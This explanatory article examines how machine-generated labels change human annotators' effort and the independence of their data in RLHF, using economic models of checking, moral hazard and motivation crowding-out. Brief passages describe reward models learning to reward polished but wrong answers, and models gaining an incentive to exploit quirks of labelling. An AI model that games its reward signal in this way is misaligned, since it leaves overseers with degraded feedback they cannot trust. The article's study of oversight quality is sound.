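# How AI-generated labels affect the effort of human annotators and the quality of their data

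## What are human labels for, and where do machine labels enter?

Data annotation is the work of attaching judgements, called labels, to items such as sentences, photographs or chatbot answers, so that the labels can train or test an AI model. Annotators may be contractors whom developers hire through data-labelling companies, research assistants or sometimes volunteers. Language models can now also produce labels cheaply and in bulk. An annotator may see these machine labels on the screen or in another browser window, or the labels may have been used at an earlier stage, before the items reached the annotator. The effect on the human-labelled data depends on how hard annotators work, whether their labels are correct, and whether those labels add any information that the machine had not already supplied. These three factors are easily confused, but they often change independently.

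### From a choice between two answers to a reward model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who was the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics, and the chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A is friendly, well laid out and names Esther Duflo, who won in 2019. Answer B, which is correct, is one flat sentence naming Elinor Ostrom, who won in 2009. An annotator compares the two and marks the better one, and this mark is called a preference label. Answer A looks better on a quick reading, and the annotator would have to do a search to find out that it is wrong.

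Developers use preference labels mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. RLHF takes advantage of the fact that, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A preference label records only which of the answers shown is better, so it can be correct even when both are poor.

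The developer collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the standard form, the probability that an annotator prefers B to A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is B's score minus A's. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when B leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices probable under this formula. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well.

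Annotators don't read most of those new answers, so a habit in their labels affects far more answers than the ones they labelled. If they tend to pick the polished answer without looking anything up, the reward model learns to give polished answers higher scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early demonstration of the method, warned that the method gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

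Developers also use human labels to evaluate finished models. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how paid raters compared the language model of that name with rival models on 1,276 tasks. Raters grade each answer separately for instruction following, factuality (using a search engine), concision, completeness and style before giving an overall preference on a seven-point scale. People also monitor systems already in use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an approach that generally keeps humans involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, but lets them delegate some judgements to AI as their trust in it changes.

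### Machine labels and their price

A reward model can be trained on choices made by a model instead of a person. Anthropic showed this in 2022 with constitutional AI, the first large documented use of AI feedback. People write a list of principles, called the constitution, which is used in both halves of the procedure Lambert describes. In one half, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, and the developer trains on the final version. In the other half, a model receives a question, some principles and two answers, and picks A or B. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters "A" and "B"; newer ones have it reason in writing first. The developer then trains the reward model on these picks, just as it would on an annotator's.

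Low cost made this attractive well beyond Anthropic. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave the same codebook to ChatGPT and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Both classified tweets and news articles from a pool of 6,183, deciding, for example, whether a tweet was about content moderation. ChatGPT's labels cost less than $0.003 each, about a thirtieth of what the crowd's cost, and were on average about 25 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy was measured as agreement with trained political science students, and the comparison included only texts on which two students agreed, which excluded many of the hard ones.

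The same study found that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time, or 97% with the randomness turned down, compared with 79% for pairs of students and 56% for pairs of crowd workers. This agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can make the same mistake twice. On a batch of tweets from January 2023, ChatGPT's relevance labels were right only 59% of the time.

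The price gap is now wider for preference labels. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the price of one from a strong model at under a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human data has high noise and low bias, while machine data has low noise and high bias. A model therefore repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do.

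Developers have responded by combining human and machine labels. In Microsoft AI's training for helpfulness and safety, the reward model learns only from human preferences, which the company buys from several vendors. AI judges, usually working from written criteria, supply a further signal that the developers can change without waiting for new human data, and simple programs check requirements that can be verified automatically, such as a word limit. The team uses the human and machine signals to correct each other. In an audit, 87.8% of answers that broke the safety policy had still received a score of 3 or more from the reward model, so any answer that an AI safety judge finds non-compliant now gets the minimum reward, whatever its other merits. The AI judges' criteria pushed answers to be longer and more heavily styled, which the team limited by using the human-trained reward model and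 the automatic checks.

Human and machine signals can correct each other in this way only if their errors differ. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists this as a condition for any gain from combining them, along with some way to exploit the difference.

Like Microsoft AI, other developers still collect feedback from people. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document published with the model, lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback. Its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still mentions crowd workers who do preference selection. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people.

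Human choices can also shape machine labels indirectly. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (checklists for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of feedback where no automatic test of correctness exists. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines them by using human choices between reports to train a model that writes checklists, which another model then applies. A modest number of human labels therefore influences many machine labels, so errors in the human labels matter more.

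### Four routes to the annotator

Machine labels enter most visibly as suggestions, which the annotator accepts or changes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) tested three designs with people who were tagging quotations: a line of "Suggested tags" under the text, the same line with a disclosure that the tags came from AI, and tags already highlighted among the options. In the Nobel example, the screen might open with A highlighted. An assistant can also show other information. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, varied whether raters saw search results, selected quotations, or the machine's reasoning, verdict or confidence. An annotator who sees only the search results has help but no suggested label to copy.

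In routing, which happens out of annotators' sight, the machine labels every item and people receive only those it is unsure about. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence. With a threshold of 0.62, they kept the machine's verdict for most of the 1,918 sentences and sent 280 to people. Whether routing improves the final labels depends on how well people label these harder items. It does change annotators' work, since they no longer see the easy items. It does not correct errors the machine makes with high confidence, because those items never reach an annotator.

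An annotator can also get a machine label privately, by pasting both answers into a chatbot and submitting its choice. The developer then records a machine label as a human one.

Finally, a company can use machine labels to score annotators. Quality control ordinarily compares their work with gold labels, carefully established answers to a sample of items. If a model writes the gold labels and chooses A for the Nobel item, an annotator who looked it up and chose B loses a point. Someone whose pay or continued access depends on that score has reason to stop searching and predict the model's answer instead. Some evidence suggests that screening annotators by agreement helps little even when people set the standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries and found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not improve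 the model.

### Effort, accuracy and independence

Effort is the mental work an annotator does to attend to an item. Accuracy is how well the label matches a gold label. A label is independent if its errors don't come from the machine's errors or another annotator's. The Nobel item shows how the three can vary separately.

| Suggested label | What the annotator does | Label | Effort | Accurate | Independent |
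|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Searches, finds Ostrom, keeps B | B | High | Yes | Yes |
| B | Accepts without reading | B | None | Yes | No |
| A | Accepts without reading | A | None | No | No |
| A | Searches, changes to B | B | High | Yes | Yes |
| None | Searches, misreads a page | A | High | No | Yes |
| None | Picks at random | B | None | Yes | Yes |

The annotators in the top two rows both submitted B, but their labels would have differed if the machine had suggested A. The one who searched would still have chosen B, and the one who copied would have chosen A. The copied label is accurate and took no effort, but it gives the developer no new information. The coin toss in the bottom row is independent of the machine but equally uninformative, so a useful label needs both independence and some skill or attention.

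A human label can be useful even if it is less accurate than the machine's. Suppose a machine and an annotator each choose between two answers, with neither answer favoured in advance. The machine is right on 90% of pairs and the annotator, working alone, on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, the chance that they are right rises from 90% to about 97%. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right falls to about 69%, low enough to justify a second look. If the annotator instead copies the machine, they agree on every pair and the chance that they are right stays at 90%, but a developer who took the copies for independent work would put it at 97%.

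Pooling several annotators relies on the same property. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, individual labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the labellers' errors had been unrelated, the second figure would have been about 81%. Some of the shortfall is expected, because some comparisons are hard for everybody and people can independently fall for the same polished answer. If three annotators all copy one suggested label, their majority vote is no more accurate than that label.

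Many preference items have no gold label against which to measure accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported significant disagreement even among labellers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The Nobel item is one of the easier ones because a single fact settles it.

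Over-reliance means accepting a wrong machine label on an item that the person would have judged correctly unaided. For example, an annotator over-relies if they accept a wrong suggestion instead of searching for the right label as they normally would. If they would have chosen the same wrong label anyway, they have made an ordinary mistake. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the label alone, so they measure over-reliance by giving the same items to people who see no suggestion. Jain and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, describe over-reliance as often a rational trade-off between the effort of thinking and its benefit.

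### What time, clicks and edits reveal

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they record signs of it, usually the time spent on each item. Participants in Jain and colleagues' unassisted condition completed about 25 ratings an hour, a little under two and a half minutes per sentence, and speeds varied enough that the team analysed only the first 28 ratings from each person. Very short times are better evidence than long ones. An annotator who decides on the Nobel item in four seconds almost certainly didn't search for the answer, though one who already knew about Ostrom wouldn't need to. An annotator who takes four minutes may have been reading carefully, talking on the phone, or consulting a chatbot in another window.

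Clicks on sources narrow things down a little. They show that a page was open, and nothing about whether anyone read it.

Edits are the easiest sign of effort to misread, because the right number depends on how accurate the machine is. If 95 of 100 suggested labels are correct, a flawless checker changes five and someone who accepts every suggestion changes none, so a low edit rate can reflect either careful checking or no checking. A high rate may reflect vigilance or overcorrection, which is changing labels that were right. Edits become informative when the researcher knows which suggestions are wrong, either from gold labels or from having planted the errors, and can count the wrong labels that annotators missed (undercorrection) separately from the correct labels they changed.

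Even a clean experiment may not fully explain why annotators work faster with suggestions. Suppose those who see suggestions finish in half the time of those who don't. They may have skipped the checking, or the suggestion may have spared them a search by giving them an answer they could quickly confirm. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on items where the suggestion was wrong helps distinguish these explanations. If the aided group is about as accurate, the extra time the unaided group spent probably added little to accuracy.

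## When does a machine label make careful work not worth the cost?

An annotator who sees a suggested label can accept it in a second or two, or spend longer checking it. If the machine is usually right, most checks don't change the label. Economists treat this as weighing the effort of a check against the chance that it corrects a mistake. Even in a very simple model of this choice, a more accurate machine can lead to less accurate labels.

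### One annotator and one suggestion

Let q be the probability that the suggested label is right. Accepting it takes no effort, while checking it takes time and attention worth c to the annotator. A check corrects a wrong suggestion with probability d and replaces a right one with a wrong one with probability f, as when someone looks up the Nobel winner and misreads the page. The annotator earns b for a correct label and nothing for a wrong one. Few employers verify every label, so b is usually an average. If an employer audits 5% of labels, it must pay $2 for each correct label in the audit to make b 10 cents.

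Checking adds (1 − q)d to the probability of a correct label and takes away qf. It pays when

b[(1 − q)d − qf] > c.

Suppose an annotator earns 10 cents for each correct label (b) and checking a suggestion costs them 1 cent (c). Checking fixes 60% of wrong suggestions (d) and spoils 5% of right ones (f). If 70% of the machine's suggestions are right, an annotator who checks 100 of them will, on average, fix 18 of the 30 wrong ones and spoil 3.5 of the 70 right ones, raising accuracy from 70% to 84.5%. That gain is worth 1.45 cents per label to the annotator, more than the 1 cent that checking costs, so the annotator checks.

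Now the employer switches to a machine that is right 80% of the time. Checking would raise accuracy to 88%, but the gain is worth only 0.8 cents per label, so the annotator accepts every suggestion. Accuracy is then 80%, lower than with the worse machine.

| Machine's accuracy | Accuracy with checking | Annotator's gain from a check, before cost | Annotator's choice | Resulting accuracy | Reward needed for checking |
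|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 1.45 cents | Check | 84.5% | 7 cents |
| 75% | 86.3% | 1.13 cents | Check | 86.3% | 9 cents |
| 80% | 88.0% | 0.80 cents | Accept | 80.0% | 12.5 cents |
| 85% | 89.8% | 0.48 cents | Accept | 85.0% | 21 cents |
| 90% | 91.5% | 0.15 cents | Accept | 90.0% | 67 cents |
| 95% | 93.3% | −0.18 cents | Accept | 95.0% | No reward is enough |

Annotators switch from careful work to accepting the machine's label when the machine's accuracy, q, reaches about 0.77. The accuracy of the final labels then drops from about 87% to 77%, and it doesn't return to 87% until the machine alone is that accurate.

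This is effort crowd-out, where annotators put in less effort because the machine label has reduced what they gain by working carefully. It can happen even if they aren't lazy, tired or too trusting. At the same point, their labels stop being independent of the machine's, so with the 80% machine, the employer pays an average of 8 cents for a label it already has.

### What depends on d and f

When the machine's accuracy (q) is above 92%, checking does harm only because annotators sometimes change a right label to a wrong one (f). If they never did, checking would always improve accuracy a little. They would still stop checking, but at a q of 83% instead of 77%, and the reward needed to make them check again would still rise, to 17 cents at 90% and $1.67 at 99%.

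The result also depends on what annotators do when they think they have found an error. At 95% machine accuracy, an annotator who checks 1,000 suggestions flags 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 47 or 48 of the right ones. An apparent error is therefore more likely to be the annotator's mistake than the machine's. An annotator who knew this would change a label only on strong evidence, which would lower f and probably d as well. A developer who stores both labels could also keep the machine's labels at first and send the 78 or so flagged items for a second look, since they include 30 of the machine's 50 errors.

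As machines improve, d will probably fall below 0.6. If a better machine no longer makes obvious mistakes, people are more likely to miss the ones it still makes. With d at 0.3, the reward needed at 80% machine accuracy is 50 cents instead of 12.5. Better tools have the opposite effect. If a link to the right source cuts the cost of a check to half a cent, the annotator keeps checking until the machine is about 85% accurate.

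The sudden drop at 0.77 comes partly from assuming a single annotator with a single cost. Suppose instead that annotators' costs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 cents. Some then stop checking at a lower machine accuracy than 0.77, and others at a higher one. The final labels are 83.8% accurate with a machine that is 70% accurate and 82.4% accurate with one that is 80% accurate, so the more accurate machine still leads to slightly worse labels.

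### Saving effort and moral hazard

An annotator who stops checking may be doing what the employer wants. If a correct label is also worth 10 cents to the employer, checking a label from the 80% machine costs 1 cent of work and adds 0.8 cents of value. The labels are less accurate than with the 70% machine, but the value of each label minus the cost of the work has risen from 7.45 to 8 cents.

If a correct label is worth 25 cents to the employer, perhaps because a reward model will generalize from it to thousands of other answers, checking the 80% machine's label produces 2 cents of value for 1 cent of work. But an annotator who earns 10 cents per correct label still won't check. Economists call this moral hazard. The annotator chooses how hard to work, the employer can't see the choice, and most of the loss from a wrong label falls on the employer. Without the check, a label's value minus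 the cost of the work averages 20.0 cents, slightly less than the 20.1 cents with the worse machine. It would be 21 cents if the annotator checked.

When an annotator spends less time checking labels, a researcher couldn't tell from that behaviour alone whether it is a saving or a loss, because that depends on what a correct label is worth to the employer.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a general form of this result. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it, check the output, and redo the task if they find an error. If the worker and the institution put the same values on success, failure and effort, giving the worker access to AI can't make the institution worse off. If the institution cares more about success than the worker does, access to AI can make the institution worse off, even though the worker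 understands the AI perfectly and acts rationally.

In one numerical example, a worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker values success 14 units more than failure, so copying the AI lowers the worker's expected benefit by 1.4 units. A worker who is poor at checking the AI's answers and needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand will keep doing it by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, copying lowers the expected benefit by only 0.7 units, so the same worker starts to copy and accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The institution, which values success 26 units more than failure and bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, ends up 1 unit worse off per task.

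Workers in this model switch abruptly between methods, because a small improvement in the AI or in their own ability to check it can change which method they prefer. Huang and colleagues find that the switch can be harmful even when it is the worker who improves, because someone who gets slightly better at checking may stop working by hand before they check well enough to make up for it. When the researchers add a penalty that rises with reliance on the AI, workers switch gradually but still delegate too much.

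The paper shows how to fit the model to real data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when assisted by the AI. The AI's own labels matched in 36.8%. Assisted readings took about a third less time. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. Whether that was moral hazard depends on how much the hospital would have paid to avoid the five-point drop in agreement with the experts, which isn't in the data.

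### The rising price of inspection

An employer who wants more checking can raise the reward for each correct label. In the example with the 80% machine, that means going from 10 to 12.5 cents. For every 100 labels, the wage bill then rises from $8 to $11 and the number of correct labels from 80 to 88. The eight extra correct labels are worth $2 to the employer, at 25 cents each, so the raise isn't worth the extra $3 in wages, even though $1 would be enough to compensate annotators for the effort of checking. Most of the extra $3 pays for labels that the machine got right anyway. The employer could recover some of it by cutting any fixed part of annotators' pay.

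Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School formalised this problem in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. The better the AI, the less likely a careful inspection is to find anything, and the more a firm must pay people to inspect carefully. Wharton's summary of the research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, lists three ways a rational firm may respond. It can delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A firm may do any of these even when careful people working with the AI would give the best results.

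Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, with data annotation as their main example. Their annotators choose how much effort to make. More effort improves the chance of catching a wrong suggestion, and checking never spoils a right one, so f is zero. Effort therefore matters only for the share of items that the machine gets wrong, p. If p halves, so does the chance that a little extra effort earns anything, and the reward per correct label has to double to keep effort the same. If annotators are risk-neutral and their pay rises linearly with the number of correct labels, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Cutting the machine's errors from 10% to 1% therefore raises the minimum expected payment tenfold.

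Yin and colleagues prove that an employer must pay more for careful work as machine errors become rarer, even under a different pay rule, such as a large bonus for a nearly perfect batch. The proof applies to any rule based only on which labels are correct, provided that an extra correct label never lowers pay. This includes random spot checks, gold items drawn from the ordinary work, and comparison with other annotators. In each case, someone who copies a 99% accurate machine looks nearly perfect. For these more complicated rules, however, they prove only that the payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the machine's error rate. That logarithm only doubles when errors fall from 10% to 1%, so a well-designed bonus might hold the cost down for some time. The result does not apply if employers pay annotators to catch deliberately planted errors, because the employer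 then decides how often errors appear.

The problem is also less severe if people know where the machine is weak. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything. Suppose that, in the checking model, the 80% machine is right on 99% of one easily recognised half of the items and on 61% of the other half. At the original 10 cents, the annotator accepts the machine's labels for the first half and checks the second, and overall accuracy is 90%. If the same errors were scattered unpredictably, the annotator would check nothing and accuracy would be 80%.

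Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion with Cachon and the economist Alex Moehring, calls this judgement of when to trust the AI a "third skill", alongside reviewing and fixing its output. An annotation interface could help annotators make that judgement by showing the machine's confidence, as long as the machine is less accurate when it is less confident.

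### Effort that follows the machine's confidence

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a recruiter who sees a machine's score between 0 and 1 for each job candidate. The recruiter uses the score to calculate the probability that the candidate is good, then either decides on that basis or investigates, at a cost, to find out for certain. If the cost is 0.2 of the value of a right decision, the recruiter investigates when the probability is between 20% and 80% and otherwise goes along with the machine.

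A more precise machine gives more scores near 0 or 1. The recruiter's guesses improve, but the recruiter investigates fewer candidates and so is certain about fewer of them. With equal numbers of good and bad candidates and a cost of 0.2, Dell'Acqua's formulas give the following results.

| Machine's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
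| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 94% | 12% | 97.8% |

Joint accuracy would be 100% with either a useless machine or a perfect one, because the recruiter would investigate everyone in the first case and wouldn't need to in the second. Accuracy therefore follows a U shape as the machine improves. This assumes perfect investigation, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is unrealistic. If effort improves the recruiter's accuracy without making it perfect, the curve becomes a J, and accuracy is highest with a perfect machine.

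The recruiter benefits from each improvement in the machine: after subtracting the effort of investigation, the average payoff in the three rows rises from 0.81 to 0.84 to 0.95. Only someone who values accuracy more than the recruiter does, such as the employer, could be worse off in the middle row than in the top one. Dell'Acqua's accompanying experiment found that recruiters with better AI made less effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise found that people make less effort when they see confident predictions.

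### Who has the final say

How hard people work also depends on whether their effort can change the outcome. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans studied this in a 2020 paper on dividing decision authority between people and AI. Their central trade-off, as Miller (2020) describes it for Stanford's business school, is that an organisation may do better to leave a decision to a person even when the AI would decide better, because people with authority have more reason to gather information.

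Suppose an annotator's pay depends on the final label, and the employer keeps the machine's label in half of all disagreements. Checking the 70% machine is then worth about 0.73 cents instead of 1.45. That is less than the check costs, so the annotator stops checking. If pay depends on the submitted label instead, being overruled doesn't reduce the annotator's pay, and who has the final say matters only to annotators who care what happens to their work.

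Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI. Replacement AI makes the decision alone and is good enough to do so. Unreliable AI also has the final say, but it is wrong often enough that people stay alert and catch some of its mistakes. Augmentation AI gives good advice to a person who makes the decision and is still motivated to work at it. Antagonistic AI also leaves the decision to a person, but it recommends choices the person dislikes, so that they work harder to justify a different one. For example, a hiring manager might read every application to avoid hiring the machine's candidate. Antagonistic AI seems a poor fit for most annotation, because annotators seldom mind which of two chatbot answers wins. It could have more effect on political or moral questions, where annotators might put the extra effort into defending their own views.

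### When the machine sometimes fails and skills fade

In the models discussed so far, an annotator's ability stays the same however little they use it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets ability change. In its model, a worker's effort adds to what skill and AI contribute, and each extra unit of input produces no more than the one before. If the AI is fully reliable and skill is fixed, the worker puts in less effort, and output stays the same or rises.

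An unreliable AI can lower output if workers must choose their effort before they know whether the AI has worked. Suppose an unskilled worker can complete a task with effort equivalent to 20% of the task's value, and the AI either completes the task or fails at it entirely. If the AI succeeds no more than 80% of the time, the worker does the whole task anyway, so it always gets done. Above 80%, the worker leaves the task to the AI, and the completion rate drops from 100% to just over 80%, returning to 100% only if the AI never fails.

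Aouad and colleagues also consider an AI that fails as often as before but contributes more when it works. Whether total output rises or falls depends on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish. If they diminish at an accelerating rate, the loss of effort can outweigh the AI's added contribution. The paradox disappears if workers can fully adapt their effort to what the AI gives them. Annotators can do this when the AI returns something garbled, but they can't tell a plausible wrong label from a right one without checking it.

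Loss of skill can also lead to the same result. The researchers assume that workers gain skill faster when they make more effort, and that skill decays over time. With more AI assistance, workers make less effort, and more of them eventually end up at lower skill levels. Average output can then fall even though the AI helps at every skill level. This requires skills that fade quickly and depend heavily on practice, so it is more likely for a newly learned speciality than for something basic such as reading. In the checking model, loss of skill would lower d. An annotator whose d fell from 0.6 to 0.4 would no longer find it worthwhile to check even the 70% machine, and would then get even less practice.

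### What annotators believe about the machine

Annotators rarely know how often the machine is right (q), so they have to guess. If they think it is right 80% of the time but the true figure is 70%, they accept every label, and accuracy is 70% instead of the 84.5% they would reach by checking. Annotators who think the figure is 70% when it is really 85% keep checking and raise accuracy to about 90%. They lose about half a cent on each check, but an employer who values a correct label at 25 cents gains.

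Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a model where workers divide limited capacity among projects. When workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI always improves total performance. They spend less effort on each project but complete more. When workers overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers total performance. When they underrate it, a better AI still improves performance, but more slowly, and their extra care can benefit the firm.

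Qi and Wang measure total output, while the checking model concerns the accuracy of each label, so their result contradicts the model less than it first appears to. An annotator who copies the 80% accurate machine produces more correct labels per hour than one who checks the 70% accurate machine, even though a larger share of the labels is wrong. The extra labels have no value to a developer who already has the machine's labels, because they are copies.

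Annotators get most of their evidence about a machine's accuracy by checking its labels. Someone who trusts the machine too much and stops checking sees few of its errors, so the mistaken belief can persist unless the employer reports audit results. Annotators who trust it too little are more likely to discover their mistake because they keep checking.

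## What did the experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation find?

In the checking model, effort is only something people want to avoid. But people also do some things because they enjoy them or think them worthwhile, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation. Motivation crowding-out is a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by an outside reward or control. In its laboratory form, the overjustification effect, people who expected a reward for an activity show less interest in it later, when no reward is offered, than people who never expected one.

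The prediction was that people rewarded for something they liked would end up doing less of it than before the rewards began. This went against the dominant psychology of the 1960s. Behaviourists had shown in decades of experiments that rewarding an action makes it more frequent, and they expected the action to return to its earlier level when the rewards stopped. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes observations that behaviourists struggled to explain, such as animals that explored and played without any reward. In some studies of primates, adding a reward even disrupted the activity.

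### Puzzles, headlines and pay

Edward Deci tested this prediction in three experiments, published in 1971 as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. In one of them, 24 students came to three sessions on different days and worked on Soma puzzles, in which the player fits blocks together to match a picture. Partway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes and told the student to do whatever they liked. The room had magazines and more puzzles. Deci secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles. Psychologists call this the free-choice measure of intrinsic motivation, and most later experiments use some version of it.

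In the second session, half of the students earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. Before the third, they heard that there was no money left to pay them.

| Average seconds spent on puzzles during the break | Session 1, nobody paid | Session 2, one group paid | Session 3, nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students paid in session 2 | 248.2 | 313.9 | 198.5 |
| Students never paid | 213.9 | 205.7 | 241.8 |

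The paid students spent about 50 seconds less on the puzzles in the last break than in the first, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. With only 12 students in each group, the difference was marginally significant. The paid group also happened to spend more time on the puzzles in the first break, so some of its later fall may have been a return to a more typical level. Ryan and colleagues, who work in the research tradition that Deci founded, concede that the study was too small and that a break in the middle of an experiment may not be a good measure of free choice, because students may still feel they have to perform.

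Deci's field experiment used two teams of four students who wrote headlines for a college newspaper. For three weeks, one team received 50 cents per headline. Deci recorded how long each headline took before, during and after this period, assuming that more motivated writers work faster. The unpaid team kept getting faster, but the paid team improved little after the payments stopped. Its members also tended to miss more work. With only two teams, almost any other difference between them could have produced this result.

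The remaining experiment repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money. Interest held steady among students who were praised and declined among those who were not. In follow-up experiments in 1972, Deci found that paying students just for showing up did not reduce their interest. Praise increased interest among men but not among women, which Deci had not predicted.

### Children who expected an award

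Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a better-controlled test in 1973, *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Rewards*. They put felt-tip pens in a nursery-school classroom and watched which children chose to draw with them. The experiment included 51 children, aged three to five, who had done so. Each child then drew for an experimenter. Some knew in advance that they would get a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest neither expected nor received one.

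One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and no award was on offer. Children who had expected the certificate spent 8.6% of their free-play time drawing with the pens, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received a certificate unexpectedly. The certificate therefore reduced later drawing only when the children had drawn in order to get it. Judges who did not know the children's groups also gave lower marks to the pictures drawn for the expected award, which averaged about 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for the no-award group and 2.9 for the unexpected-award group.

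Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976), in *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, tested a programme of rewards, which might have a different effect from a single certificate. Children earned rewards for time spent on particular activities, and they spent more time on those activities while the rewards lasted. After the rewards stopped, two of the three rewarded groups spent less time on them than the control group.

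### Blood, fines and small payments

Economists became interested in the subject through the work of Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), he compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, which bought part of its supply. He argued that payment discouraged people who gave out of generosity and attracted donors with a reason to hide illnesses. Comparing two countries can't establish this, because their health systems differ in many other ways.

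Experiments on blood donation have since given mixed results. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, offered some people in Sweden a small payment for becoming donors. The payment almost halved the number of women who agreed but had no significant effect on men. The fall among women disappeared when people could give the money to charity instead. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013), in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, reviewed field studies of actual donations and found that 18 of 19 incentives increased them. Any crowding-out in those 18 cases was weaker than the attraction of the reward.

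In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied a penalty for lateness at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. Teachers had to stay behind when parents came late to collect their children. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, around $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres roughly doubled, with no such change at the other four. Lateness remained at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

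Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teachers until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the $3 fine that the consequences were mild. In that case, the fine changed what parents believed without affecting how much they cared about the teachers. The observed arrival times fit both explanations.

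In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same two economists gave 160 students a 50-question test. Everyone received 60 shekels for taking part, and some also earned money for each correct answer.

| Extra pay per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a companion experiment, pairs of high-school students collected donations door to door. Unpaid pairs raised an average of about 239 shekels, pairs who earned a 1% commission raised 154, and pairs who earned 10% raised 219. The commission did not come out of the donations. These drops occurred while people were still being paid, unlike those in the laboratory studies of puzzles and drawing.

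Frey and Jegen (2001) reviewed evidence from both fields in *Motivation Crowding Theory* and gave the economists' version a simple mathematical form. People keep doing more of an activity until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. A payment can change both sides of this comparison. Let b be the change in the benefit of doing a little more when pay rises slightly, and c the change in its cost. The resulting change in how much people do is

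(b − c) / k,

where k is a positive number that reflects how quickly the cost of doing more catches up with the benefit. Ordinary economics concentrates on c, which is negative because the payment offsets some of the cost. If pay also spoils people's enjoyment or their sense of doing good, b is negative too. With b at −2 and c at −3, people do more despite the crowding-out. With b at −4, they do less.

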